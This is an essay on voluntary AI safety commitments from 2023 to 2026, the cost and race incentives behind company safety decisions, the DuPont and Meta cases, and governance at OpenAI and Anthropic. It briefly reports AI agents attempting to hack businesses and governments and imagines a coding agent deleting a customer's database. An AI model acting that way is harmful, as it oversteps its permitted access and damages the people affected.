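# Voluntary AI safety commitments, company incentives and the evidence from whistleblowers

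## What the companies promised, and who inside them decides

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies to test their systems for dangerous abilities, publish what they find, protect the systems from theft and, in some cases, hold a system back. Most of the large developers have made several such promises since July 2023, usually at a government's invitation. Some places, such as the European Union, also have binding rules, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that much of AI policy worldwide still relies on what large companies voluntarily agree to do. This reliance matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

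### Terms

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company to limit a harm, with no legal penalty for breaking it. In 2023, for example, OpenAI and six other companies told the White House that they would publish a safety report with each significant new model. Wang and colleagues point out that, without a penalty, a company can refuse to sign, or it can sign and then do nothing, do half of what it promised, or do the work in a way that no outsider can check.

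Self-regulation is broader than voluntary commitments and covers rules that a company or an industry sets and enforces on itself. A developer that bans certain uses of its model and cuts off customers who break the ban is regulating itself, even if it never promised anyone it would.

An external harm, which economists call an externality, is damage that a company causes to others. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, have tried to hack other businesses and governments and have sometimes succeeded, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. A business that is attacked has to investigate, repair its systems and explain the attack to its customers. The developer pays none of these costs unless a court or a settlement requires it to.

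An internal report is a warning given to a manager, a hotline or the board. A tester makes one if she tells the head of her team that a new model will help plan an attack on a water company's network when it ought to refuse. She is also a whistleblower, which means a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the company. People tend to use the word only for those who go to a newspaper or a regulator, but the wider sense is more useful here because most of what happens to a warning can happen inside the company.

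### The promises, 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, which makes 16. Some of the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) are acts that an outsider could in principle look for. The companies promised that their own staff and outsiders would red-team every major release (deliberately try to make the model misbehave), with attention to weapons, hacking and the model's ability to copy itself. They promised to publish each significant new model's capabilities, limits and safety tests, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Other commitments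 are much looser. The companies promised to "work toward" sharing information, to "prioritize" research on societal risks, and to build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change, which is hard to distinguish from their ordinary business.

The July 2023 wording also left a gap. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company whose models trailed the leader's could have released a new one without triggering those commitments. Wang and colleagues report that the White House changed this in September, so that each company compared a new model with its own best one.

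Nobody presented the 2023 commitments as law. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues arrived. Regulators would not enforce them, and experts thought the companies were already doing most of what they had promised, according to The Boston Globe's *Seven AI companies agree to safeguards after pressure from the White House* (2023). Nor did anyone set up a way to monitor them. When Wang and colleagues came to score the signatories, they first had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, because the original wording gave no test for when a company had done enough. (Their scores belong with the record of how companies kept their promises, which a later section takes up.)

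The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 with 16 organisations, nine of which had already signed in Washington. The newcomers included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China and Elon Musk's xAI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

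The Seoul summit added the safety framework, a published document in which a developer specifies which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The signatories agreed to publish one each before the next summit, in France. AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out what a framework contains. The company names thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and checks how close its models are to them. It also describes the safeguards meant to keep the risk below the thresholds and the steps it will take if a model reaches one anyway. A framework might, for example, set a threshold at real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. If tests showed a model reaching that point, the company would have to add filters and tighter security before going further. The signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system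 at all" if no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold. As written, this promise is much stronger than anything in the 2023 list.

The Seoul commitments leave nearly all the details to the company, though. It sets the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is low enough. It may also change its approach later, provided it publishes the change and its reasons. Two developers could therefore comply fully and still set very different thresholds, and one of them could change its threshold after a model had come close to it.

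So the frameworks are best thought of as further promises, one per company, that the Seoul signatories promised to make. About two months after Seoul, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called them by another common name, responsible scaling policies, and noted that no binding American rule then required the companies to follow through.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is the most recent American promise. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it is mostly about supervision. According to ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company undertook to build four layers:

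- controls that monitor models during training and use for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems
- an internal team with the power to make sure those controls work and that somebody fixes what is wrong
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of the above and sees to it that problems get fixed

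The Accord is voluntary, and its terms give nobody the power to enforce it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", and that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* identifies other gaps, including the lack of a list of sanctions and of a body to decide whether a company's controls are "robust".

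The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes the Accord, raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. The charge would presumably be that the company misled people, not that it ran a dangerous model. Cato concedes that the Accord's enforceability "remains to be seen".

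The signatories have at least put dates on it since. After they met administration officials on 3 December 2026, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is less firm. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January to review compliance.

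On 9 November, between the Accord and that meeting, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government. The developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. BetaKit reported that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

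In Paris, companies and governments also addressed employees who see a danger. In the earlier 2023 and Seoul commitments, staff appear mainly as a security risk. The companies promised safeguards against "insider threats", people who might steal or leak a model, but neither list includes a channel for workers who want to raise an alarm. In Paris the developers recognised "the importance" of reporting lines that protect internal researchers, which is weaker than a commitment to build them. The governments went further and committed to offer secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers.

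### Who tests, who reports, who sets the date, who can stop it

Companies made all of these promises, but particular people have to run a test or call off a launch. A model release is easier to follow as a series of decisions, and the promises cover some of those decisions much better than others.

Developers do much of the testing themselves, but the 2023 signatories also promised external red-teaming, and the Accord brings in an auditor to check whether the company's controls work. The company chooses that auditor, and the government does not license the candidates. The American government also offers its own voluntary reviews. Trump ordered a framework for them in June 2026, and a White House official said that it was finished by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release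 of WH AI Framework* (2026), a letter from advocates for AI policy, was still asking the President to publish the framework.

Someone then has to report the results, both within the company and to the public. The tester's findings normally go to her manager and then to whoever runs the product. Under the Accord, the internal team and the auditor would also report to a committee of the board, so a director could learn of a bad result that the product's managers had played down. The company writes the public report, and under the 2023 commitments it may leave out dangerous-capability results that it thinks irresponsible to disclose. That exception is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon would itself be dangerous, but readers cannot tell whether the company left something out for safety or for its own convenience. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy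 group, told Transformer in 2024 that outsiders knew neither the results of the companies' red-teaming nor exactly what they were testing for.

The promises are weakest on release dates. The 2023 and Seoul commitments set no minimum time for testing and don't specify who chooses the date. OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024 shows what can happen as a result. Transformer, drawing on a Washington Post article, reported that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing through in one week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. This is one person's account, and OpenAI could have cancelled the party. But the order of events matters to the testers. If they report a worrying finding before the date is set, it can inform the choice of date, but after that, acting on it may mean disappointing everyone who has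 planned around the launch.

Under the Seoul commitments, "organisations" commit to hold a model back based on their own assessments. The signatories also promised to assign roles and responsibilities, but the commitments don't settle whether the person responsible for safety can overrule the person responsible for the product. The Accord's board committee must make sure that problems get fixed. That might come to include delaying a launch, though the wording that ANI quotes gives the committee no explicit veto. Rugaber and colleagues reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the Accord, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress sometimes includes "not training a model". OpenAI made that decision itself, and none of the promises gives an outside body the power to stop a release.

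The tester in the earlier example cannot stop anything herself. Her warning has to reach someone with authority over the date, and each person who receives it along the way can forward it, soften it or drop it.

### Two claims

Critics of self-regulation make two claims about this arrangement, and the sections that follow test both.

One claim is that companies neglect harms when fixing them would mean spending money, accepting a delay, weakening a product or losing a customer. This is narrower than saying that companies do not care about safety, and it changes what counts as evidence. Developers have their own reasons to protect unreleased model weights, which the 2023 commitments treat as core intellectual property, so protecting them is little evidence for or against the claim. If a developer holds back a profitable model for months because of a test result, when most of the danger would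 have fallen on strangers, that is real evidence against it.

The other claim is that managers often set aside internal warnings about such harms. They may ignore a warning, promise a fix that never comes, or understand the warning and decide to go ahead anyway. How often this happens is hard to establish. Warnings that led managers to act seldom become news, so the public cases probably overrepresent failures. But the public cases also leave out any warnings that someone successfully suppressed.

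One claim can be true without the other. A company might listen carefully to every warning and still decline to pay for the repair. Another might miss warnings about problems it would gladly have fixed because nobody passed them on. A better hotline would do nothing for the first company, but it might be all the second one needs.

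## When a company pays to prevent a harm: the cost calculation

The claim that companies neglect harms when prevention is expensive is a claim about incentives, and a short inequality captures most of it. Suppose a company finds a hazard in one of its products. If it cares only about its own finances, it will fix the hazard when

C < d × (s × H + R)

C is the cost of the fix, including any revenue lost if it delays a launch. H is the harm in money terms to everyone who suffers it, and d is how much the fix lowers the probability of that harm. The borne share, s, is the fraction of the harm's cost that the company itself pays, for example through court judgments and settlements. R is the reputation and business the company would lose.

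The fix is worth making for society as a whole whenever its cost, C, is less than d × H. This calculation leaves out R because customers who leave one company mostly take their money to another. If C is below society's threshold but above the company's, the fix is worth making for the public but not for the company.

Real companies have motives besides profit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, also assume in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that developers want only profit. They use this assumption as a worst case and say they don't find it plausible, since the people who run and staff companies usually care about not hurting others. They also warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can be self-fulfilling.

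### A worked example

Imagine a developer whose testers find that users can talk its new model into helping them break into hospital networks. Better filters would cost $50m, including a few weeks' delay, and would cut the probability of a serious attack by five percentage points, so d is 0.05. An attack would do $2bn of damage. The developer would end up paying a fifth of that, so s is 0.2, and would lose another $200m in custom. (All of these numbers are invented.)

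Society gains 0.05 × $2bn, or $100m, which is twice what the filters cost. The company gains 0.05 × ($400m + $200m), or $30m. It would be spending $50m to save $30m, so it does not fix the problem, even if it has no ill intent and estimates the risk correctly.

The company would break even if the share it bears rose to 0.4, because its expected saving would then be 0.05 × ($800m + $200m), or $50m. Alternatively, the government could require the filters and fine companies that leave them out. The company is now $20m short of breaking even, so the expected fine would have to be $20m. That means a fine of $80m if the regulator has a 25% chance of detecting the omission, or $40m if the chance is 50%.

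Each alternative to self-regulation changes a different term in the calculation. Liability raises s. Mandatory duties introduce the fine, which a regulator can impose before any hospital loses its network. Whistleblowers raise the chance of detection, because the engineers who were told to skip the filters know they are missing, which is hard to see from outside.

Doubling the fine probably deters a company less than doubling the chance of detection, although both double the expected fine. Shapira and Zingales (2026) argue in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* that heavier sanctions don't reduce a company's incentive to suppress information and may increase it. A company facing an $80m fine has more to gain from hiding the omission than one facing $40m, so the chance of detection might fall below 25%. The size of s is also limited because a court cannot collect more than the company has, which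 matters most for the largest harms.

The calculation also depends on the probability of a rare attack, which nobody can measure to within a few percentage points. That gives the manager who wants to ship some freedom in choosing an estimate. If she decides that the filters cut the risk by 2.5 points instead of five, society's gain falls to $50m and the fix no longer looks worthwhile even for the public. She may believe this estimate, and Askell and colleagues point out that a company honestly overconfident about its system will also underinvest in making it safe.

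### What a competitor does to the sum

Part of the $50m cost depends on what rivals do. Suppose $20m is engineering work and the other $30m is revenue lost when customers switch to a competitor during the delay. If the competitor also delays its release to make the same fix, those customers stay, and the fix costs only $20m. The table shows what two such companies, A and B, gain or lose compared with both releasing without delay.

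| | B delays and fixes | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays and fixes** | A gains $10m, B gains $10m | A loses $20m, B gains $30m |
| **A releases at once** | A gains $30m, B loses $20m | neither gains or loses |

If both delay, each spends $20m to save $30m. But A is $20m better off releasing at once whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both release, although each would be better off if both delayed. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and they fear it would produce a "race to the bottom" on safety in AI development.

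With these payoffs, a joint promise, which is roughly what the Seoul commitments are, does not by itself change the companies' incentives. Even if A is certain that B will keep its word, A makes $30m by breaking its own and $10m by keeping it. An expected fine of just over $20m for releasing without the fix would make waiting the better choice for A whatever B does.

Trust starts to matter once A has less to gain from releasing while B waits. Suppose A would earn only $5m by releasing alone, because customers would hear that it had skipped the fix and enough of them would mind. A would then want to wait if B waited and release if B released. Let p be the probability A assigns to B waiting. In millions of dollars, waiting is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) to A and releasing is worth 5p, so A does better by waiting only if p is above 0.8. A promise that no outsider can check is unlikely to give A that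 much confidence in a competitor, but audits might.

Askell and colleagues list trust as one of five factors that make cooperation more likely. The other four concern the payoffs: a larger gain when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller reward for exploiting another company's caution, and a worse result when nobody is careful. They cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. If rivals believed such a promise, losing the race would harm them less.

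*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between more than two teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The model also includes "enmity", which is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster.

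When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them and μ is the gap between the lowest and highest possible capability. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the enmity between two teams is halved to 0.5, they choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

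In this model, rivalry alone is enough to make a company risk a disaster. The winner gets nothing from a disaster, unlike the developer in the hospital example, which profits at strangers' expense.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams in the example know each other's capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This complicates the case for developers publishing more. The safety reports that companies promised the White House contain evidence about safeguards, which may build the trust that cooperation needs, but also evidence about models' abilities, from which a rival may learn how little time it has.

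How much of this applies to real AI companies depends on how valuable it is to be first. The 2013 model assumes a single finish line and a single prize. Askell and colleagues accept that there may be no such prize, since a company that arrives second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some scholars think latecomers often do better. They also note that one-off tables like the one above are too pessimistic, because companies deal with each other repeatedly and one that breaks an agreement can expect its rivals to retaliate.

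Drug companies also race to market, yet drug safety has not generally collapsed. Askell and colleagues argue that this is because regulation, liability and market pressure have already made safety failures expensive for companies in older industries. If that is right, competition is most dangerous where companies bear only a small share of the cost of the harm they cause.

### DuPont's river of PFOA and Meta's ceiling

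Companies rarely publish these calculations, but lawsuits and leaks have exposed some of them. For decades the chemical company DuPont used a compound called PFOA to make Teflon. By 1984 its executives knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood, and that year they learned it had entered the water supplies of nearby communities. They could stop using it, keep using it and pay to reduce the pollution, or continue as before. They chose to continue as before and doubled production.

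Shapira and Zingales reconstructed DuPont's decision from thousands of internal documents. They calculate that, even if the executives had foreseen a $1bn penalty, polluting without controls could still have been profitable as long as they put the chance of detection and punishment below 19%. One reason is that DuPont began paying significant sanctions only 33 years after the decision. $1bn in 2017 was worth only $100m in 1984, which implies a discount rate of about 7% a year. The inequality at the start of this section leaves out delay, which can greatly shrink the company's side of it without reducing the harm.

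Shapira and Zingales cannot confirm what probability the executives had in mind. They infer that it was low because DuPont was held to account only through a series of unlikely events. They also study only one case, though they chose DuPont because it was the kind of respected, long-term company that should have been easiest to deter.

Meta limited how much revenue a safety team could cost it, according to an internal document from February 2025 that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on 6 November 2025. The team, which vetted suspicious advertisers on Facebook and Instagram, could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of 2025. Revenue for those six months was $90bn, so the limit was about $135m. Revenue lost from legitimate ads that the team blocked by mistake also counted towards it. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of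 Reuters* has the full text of the report.

In Horwitz's account, the limit applied to one team for half a year, so Fortune (2025) was a little too broad in describing it as the most revenue Meta was willing to give up to crack down on suspicious ads. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager overseeing the work seems to have taken it more seriously, writing "We have specific revenue guardrails" and urging caution.

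According to other documents in the same articles, Meta expected fines of up to $1bn. It was earning $3.5bn every six months from just the scam ads that carried "higher legal risk", an amount that would almost certainly exceed the cost of any regulatory settlement, according to a November 2024 document. The $135m ceiling is less than 4% of that $3.5bn. Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, according to the November 2024 document, though Stone denied that this was company policy.

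Meta also had a fix available and had priced it. Checking the identity of every advertiser would have cost about $2bn, plus up to 4.8% of revenue from the advertisers it would drive away, or nearly $8bn on 2024's figures. Meta declined to do it worldwide. (Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools.)

Taiwan changed the calculation by threatening a fine of $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit there, and the company rushed to comply. This was a real case of the expected fine in the worked example, and it worked within Taiwan. But Meta's systems then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries, and staff noted that the harm would move to those countries along with the revenue.

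Liability would have been a bigger threat. Meta estimated in one internal analysis that proposed rules making it responsible for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3bn.

Meta rejects the account these documents give. IBTimes UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew* reports that, by Meta's own count, the company removed 159 million scam ads in 2025 and user complaints fell by more than half over 18 months. Meta also wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026. If it reaches that target, it will have done much of what it had earlier declined to do.

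It would be doing so under legal pressure, however. Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, alleging that the company profited from scam ads and helped create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). In an earlier suit, Meta argued that its terms of service never promised to shield users from all misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). If courts accept such arguments, the share of the harm's cost that the company bears stays low.

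Scam ads test a company's willingness to prevent harm more severely than most AI hazards do, because the ads themselves bring in revenue, while a model's ability to help hackers is usually an unwanted by-product. Still, Meta signed the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the 2026 Accord, and the documents suggest how one signatory weighs harm to people outside the company when preventing it is expensive.

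### When safety pays for itself

Defenders of self-regulation reasonably reply that R can be very large. When a company hurts its customers, they leave, good engineers don't want to work there, insurers charge it more and investors sell. If these losses are big enough, the company will pay for safety even if no law requires it.

There is solid evidence that reputational damage can cost a firm far more than a fine. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied how share prices reacted when British regulators announced that a firm had broken financial rules, starting from 341 cases between 2001 and 2011. During that period, regulators announced nothing until they had closed a case and set the penalty, so the share price reacted all at once and the researchers could separate the fine from the rest of the loss. On average, the reputational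 loss was nearly nine times the fine.

But the reputational loss appeared only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. When the victims were third parties, such as people harmed by money laundering, the announcement had no effect on the share price. Armour and colleagues' explanation is that customers have a reason to demand better terms or go elsewhere when a firm cheats other customers, but not when it harms strangers. They also found that larger firms suffered smaller reputational losses, so reputation may do less to discipline the biggest technology companies.

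Meta's priorities fit this pattern. In 2022, according to the articles that the Pulitzer Prizes honoured, the company told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams risked upsetting advertisers and public figures. Ordinary users, who didn't pay Meta, were losing money to other kinds of fraud at the same time.

The market gives an AI developer a strong incentive to prevent its coding agent from deleting a customer's database. The customer would notice within minutes, know whose product did it and be able to cancel the contract. The fix may also pay for itself, since an agent that follows instructions more reliably is easier to sell. When a failure is embarrassing but minor, such as a chatbot insulting a celebrity, the company's loss, R, may exceed the harm itself, and the company may spend more on prevention than the public would think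 worthwhile.

Recruits can respond to some things that customers never see, and Askell and colleagues note that technology workers have already shown they care about how their employers' systems affect society. Reputation disciplines managers less when the harm takes a long time to surface. According to Shapira and Zingales, by the time DuPont's pollution became public, everyone relevant from the 1980s had died, retired or come through unscathed.

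Insurers charge a premium every year, so a company starts paying for a distant liability now, which would have helped in DuPont's case. But the premium covers only the harm the company could have to pay for. If courts would never make the developer pay for an attack on a hospital, its insurer has no reason to ask about the filters. Investors have much the same limitation, since they lose money only when the company does.

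Market pressure gives a company reason to prevent harms that are visible, quick and traceable to it, especially when they fall on people who do business with it. Shapira and Zingales similarly conclude from the DuPont case that reputation deters harms that are "immediate, concentrated, and certain" but fails to deter those that are delayed, dispersed and probabilistic.

Several dangers the voluntary commitments were meant to address are of the second kind. If a model helps someone plan a biological attack, the victims will probably not be the developer's customers, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used. The slow loss of trust in online information, an example from Askell and colleagues, is spread across so many people and products that it would be hard to hold any one company responsible.

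When an AI agent breaks into a stranger's business, the developer's likely loss falls somewhere in between. Going by the British findings, the damage to its reputation should be small, because the victim isn't a customer. But customers who run the same agent on their own networks have more reason to worry than bank depositors who read about money laundering, so the developer may well lose business if investigators can trace the attack.

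Without the $200m of custom lost through reputational damage, the developer's expected saving from the filters in the worked example drops from $30m to $20m. The developer would then need to face an expected fine of $30m to break even, which means an actual fine of $120m if the chance of detection is 25%. Armour, Mayer and Polo drew the same lesson for financial regulators in a VoxEU column, arguing that penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties.

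## Boards, trusts and safety teams: attempts to change incentives from inside

The developer in the hospital example skips the filters because they would leave it $20m worse off. Even without a new law, it might buy them if the people deciding had no financial stake in the result. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried something like this by giving power over the company to directors or trustees who are supposed to put its mission first. Appointing such people costs a company little, but when they do something expensive, everyone who owns part of the company has a reason to resist.

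### What the legal form allows

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, so they could lawfully make decisions that cost investors a great deal of money.

Anthropic chose a milder form, the public benefit corporation. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing, the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors with this duty can spend $50m on filters that save the company only $30m, and can cite the hospitals' interests if a shareholder complains.

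Directors can also decide not to, because Delaware law largely leaves the balance to them and only shareholders can sue over it. In a listed company, those who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2m worth, whichever is less. A hospital that lost its network in an attack could not bring such a suit as a victim. This legal form therefore protects directors who want to pay for safety but puts little pressure on others to do so.

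### OpenAI, 17 to 21 November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They had the legal power to do this without any investor's consent. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

Over the weekend and into Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. In a letter, they demanded that the directors resign and reinstate Altman. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed him, signed it. Many employees had also been waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86bn, and the deal was unlikely to survive a mass departure.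 Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

One reading is that financial interests overcame the nonprofit's legal control. The directors had no shares to lose, but the staff did, and the staff could destroy the company by leaving. Microsoft's offer made that threat easy to carry out. The nonprofit could not stop employees from resigning and quickly starting similar work elsewhere.

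The other reading is that the board explained itself badly. The staff letter complained that the directors had never supplied written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests. Employees therefore had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation they couldn't assess. Former directors have since given much fuller accounts, and Gioino notes that some testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that Altman had misled them.

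Accounts differ on whether the dismissal was about safety. Gioino writes that it reportedly was, in part. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired after the crisis, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety. This conclusion calls for some caution because the firm's client was the company Altman was again running. A loss of trust in the chief executive is also hard to separate from a worry about safety when directors depend on him for information.

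The two readings are compatible, and the episode doesn't show how much each explains, because the board never made its full case. The directors' silence probably explains why so few employees sided with them, while the money at stake explains why staying neutral was also unattractive. If the directors had published their evidence on the first day, they might have kept a few hundred people, which could have been enough to keep the company running. But they would still have been asking those people to risk a large payment.

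Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose paper Gioino describes, think the problem lies in the design. They compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by between $20bn and $26bn over the next few months. Unilever overrode the directors in 2022, gave the licensee permanent rights and later spun off its ice cream business.

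Fried thinks both sets of guardians hurt investors and damaged their own cause. He points out that Altman is still at OpenAI, while the directors who cared about safety are gone. That is a fair description of what followed, but nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had kept quiet.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI turned its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have challenged the plan, so they were able to set conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint every director of the company. Under Delaware's conditions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security matters. OpenAI must also give the Delaware attorney general advance notice of significant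 changes to its governance.

The most practical power belongs to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can order OpenAI to halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds permit it. This closes part of the gap in the Seoul commitments, which let a company judge its models against thresholds it had set. Halting a release is also a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. Employees might object to a three-month delay, but they would be less likely to resign over it, so the committee can use its power without putting the whole company at risk.

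The committee's independence is less certain. Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but nearly every other Foundation director does, and Fried says Altman selected the current board. A director who had just approved a revenue plan would have to help block the product it depends on. The committee also relies on the company's staff to tell it when a model is dangerous.

Fried also worries about the opposite problem. He argues that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023, and that successors less friendly to management could cause another crisis. He is not very concerned that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, since the conditions on safety remain. If the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. But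 OpenAI would at least have to ask, whereas a company can change a purely voluntary commitment and announce it afterwards.

### Anthropic's Trust and the share listing

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It has five seats for trustees who are meant to have no financial stake in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that four were filled in October 2026, by the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. The trustees hold one special share, which lets them elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. In May 2025 the trust appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to the board, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*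 (2025).

Trustees who thought a new model too dangerous to release would have to act through the board. They cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They could press the directors they had elected and, if that failed, replace them with people who would order a delay. By then the model might already be on sale. The board's own safety and risk committee is closer to such decisions. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former official from the first Trump White House.

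Before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could also abolish the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried thinks the arrangement might work because of this "kill switch", since trustees who fear removal will back off before they do what the Ben & Jerry's directors did. For people outside the company, that is also its weakness. Investors would be unlikely to abolish the Trust over $20m of hospital filters, but they might if the trustees tried to withhold Anthropic's best model for a year.

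Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. Its shares were priced at $83 on 18 November and began trading the next day, according to *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026). The Trust kept its majority of the board, but the seven co-founders took majority control of general matters through a single share, which carries 50.1% of the vote however many shares anyone else buys. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of them can decide how to cast that vote. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

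Outside shareholders cannot vote to make Anthropic more or less careful, but the founders may be able to. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI closely, read the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees get special votes on this kind of question, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the people whose decisions the trustees are meant to check are also the people best placed to overrule them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz also says the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

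Anthropic told investors that its mission may cost them money. In a draft prospectus quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, it warned of decisions that "may negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock", the stock the public can buy, and said it might delay or abandon business opportunities. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, it also acknowledged that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

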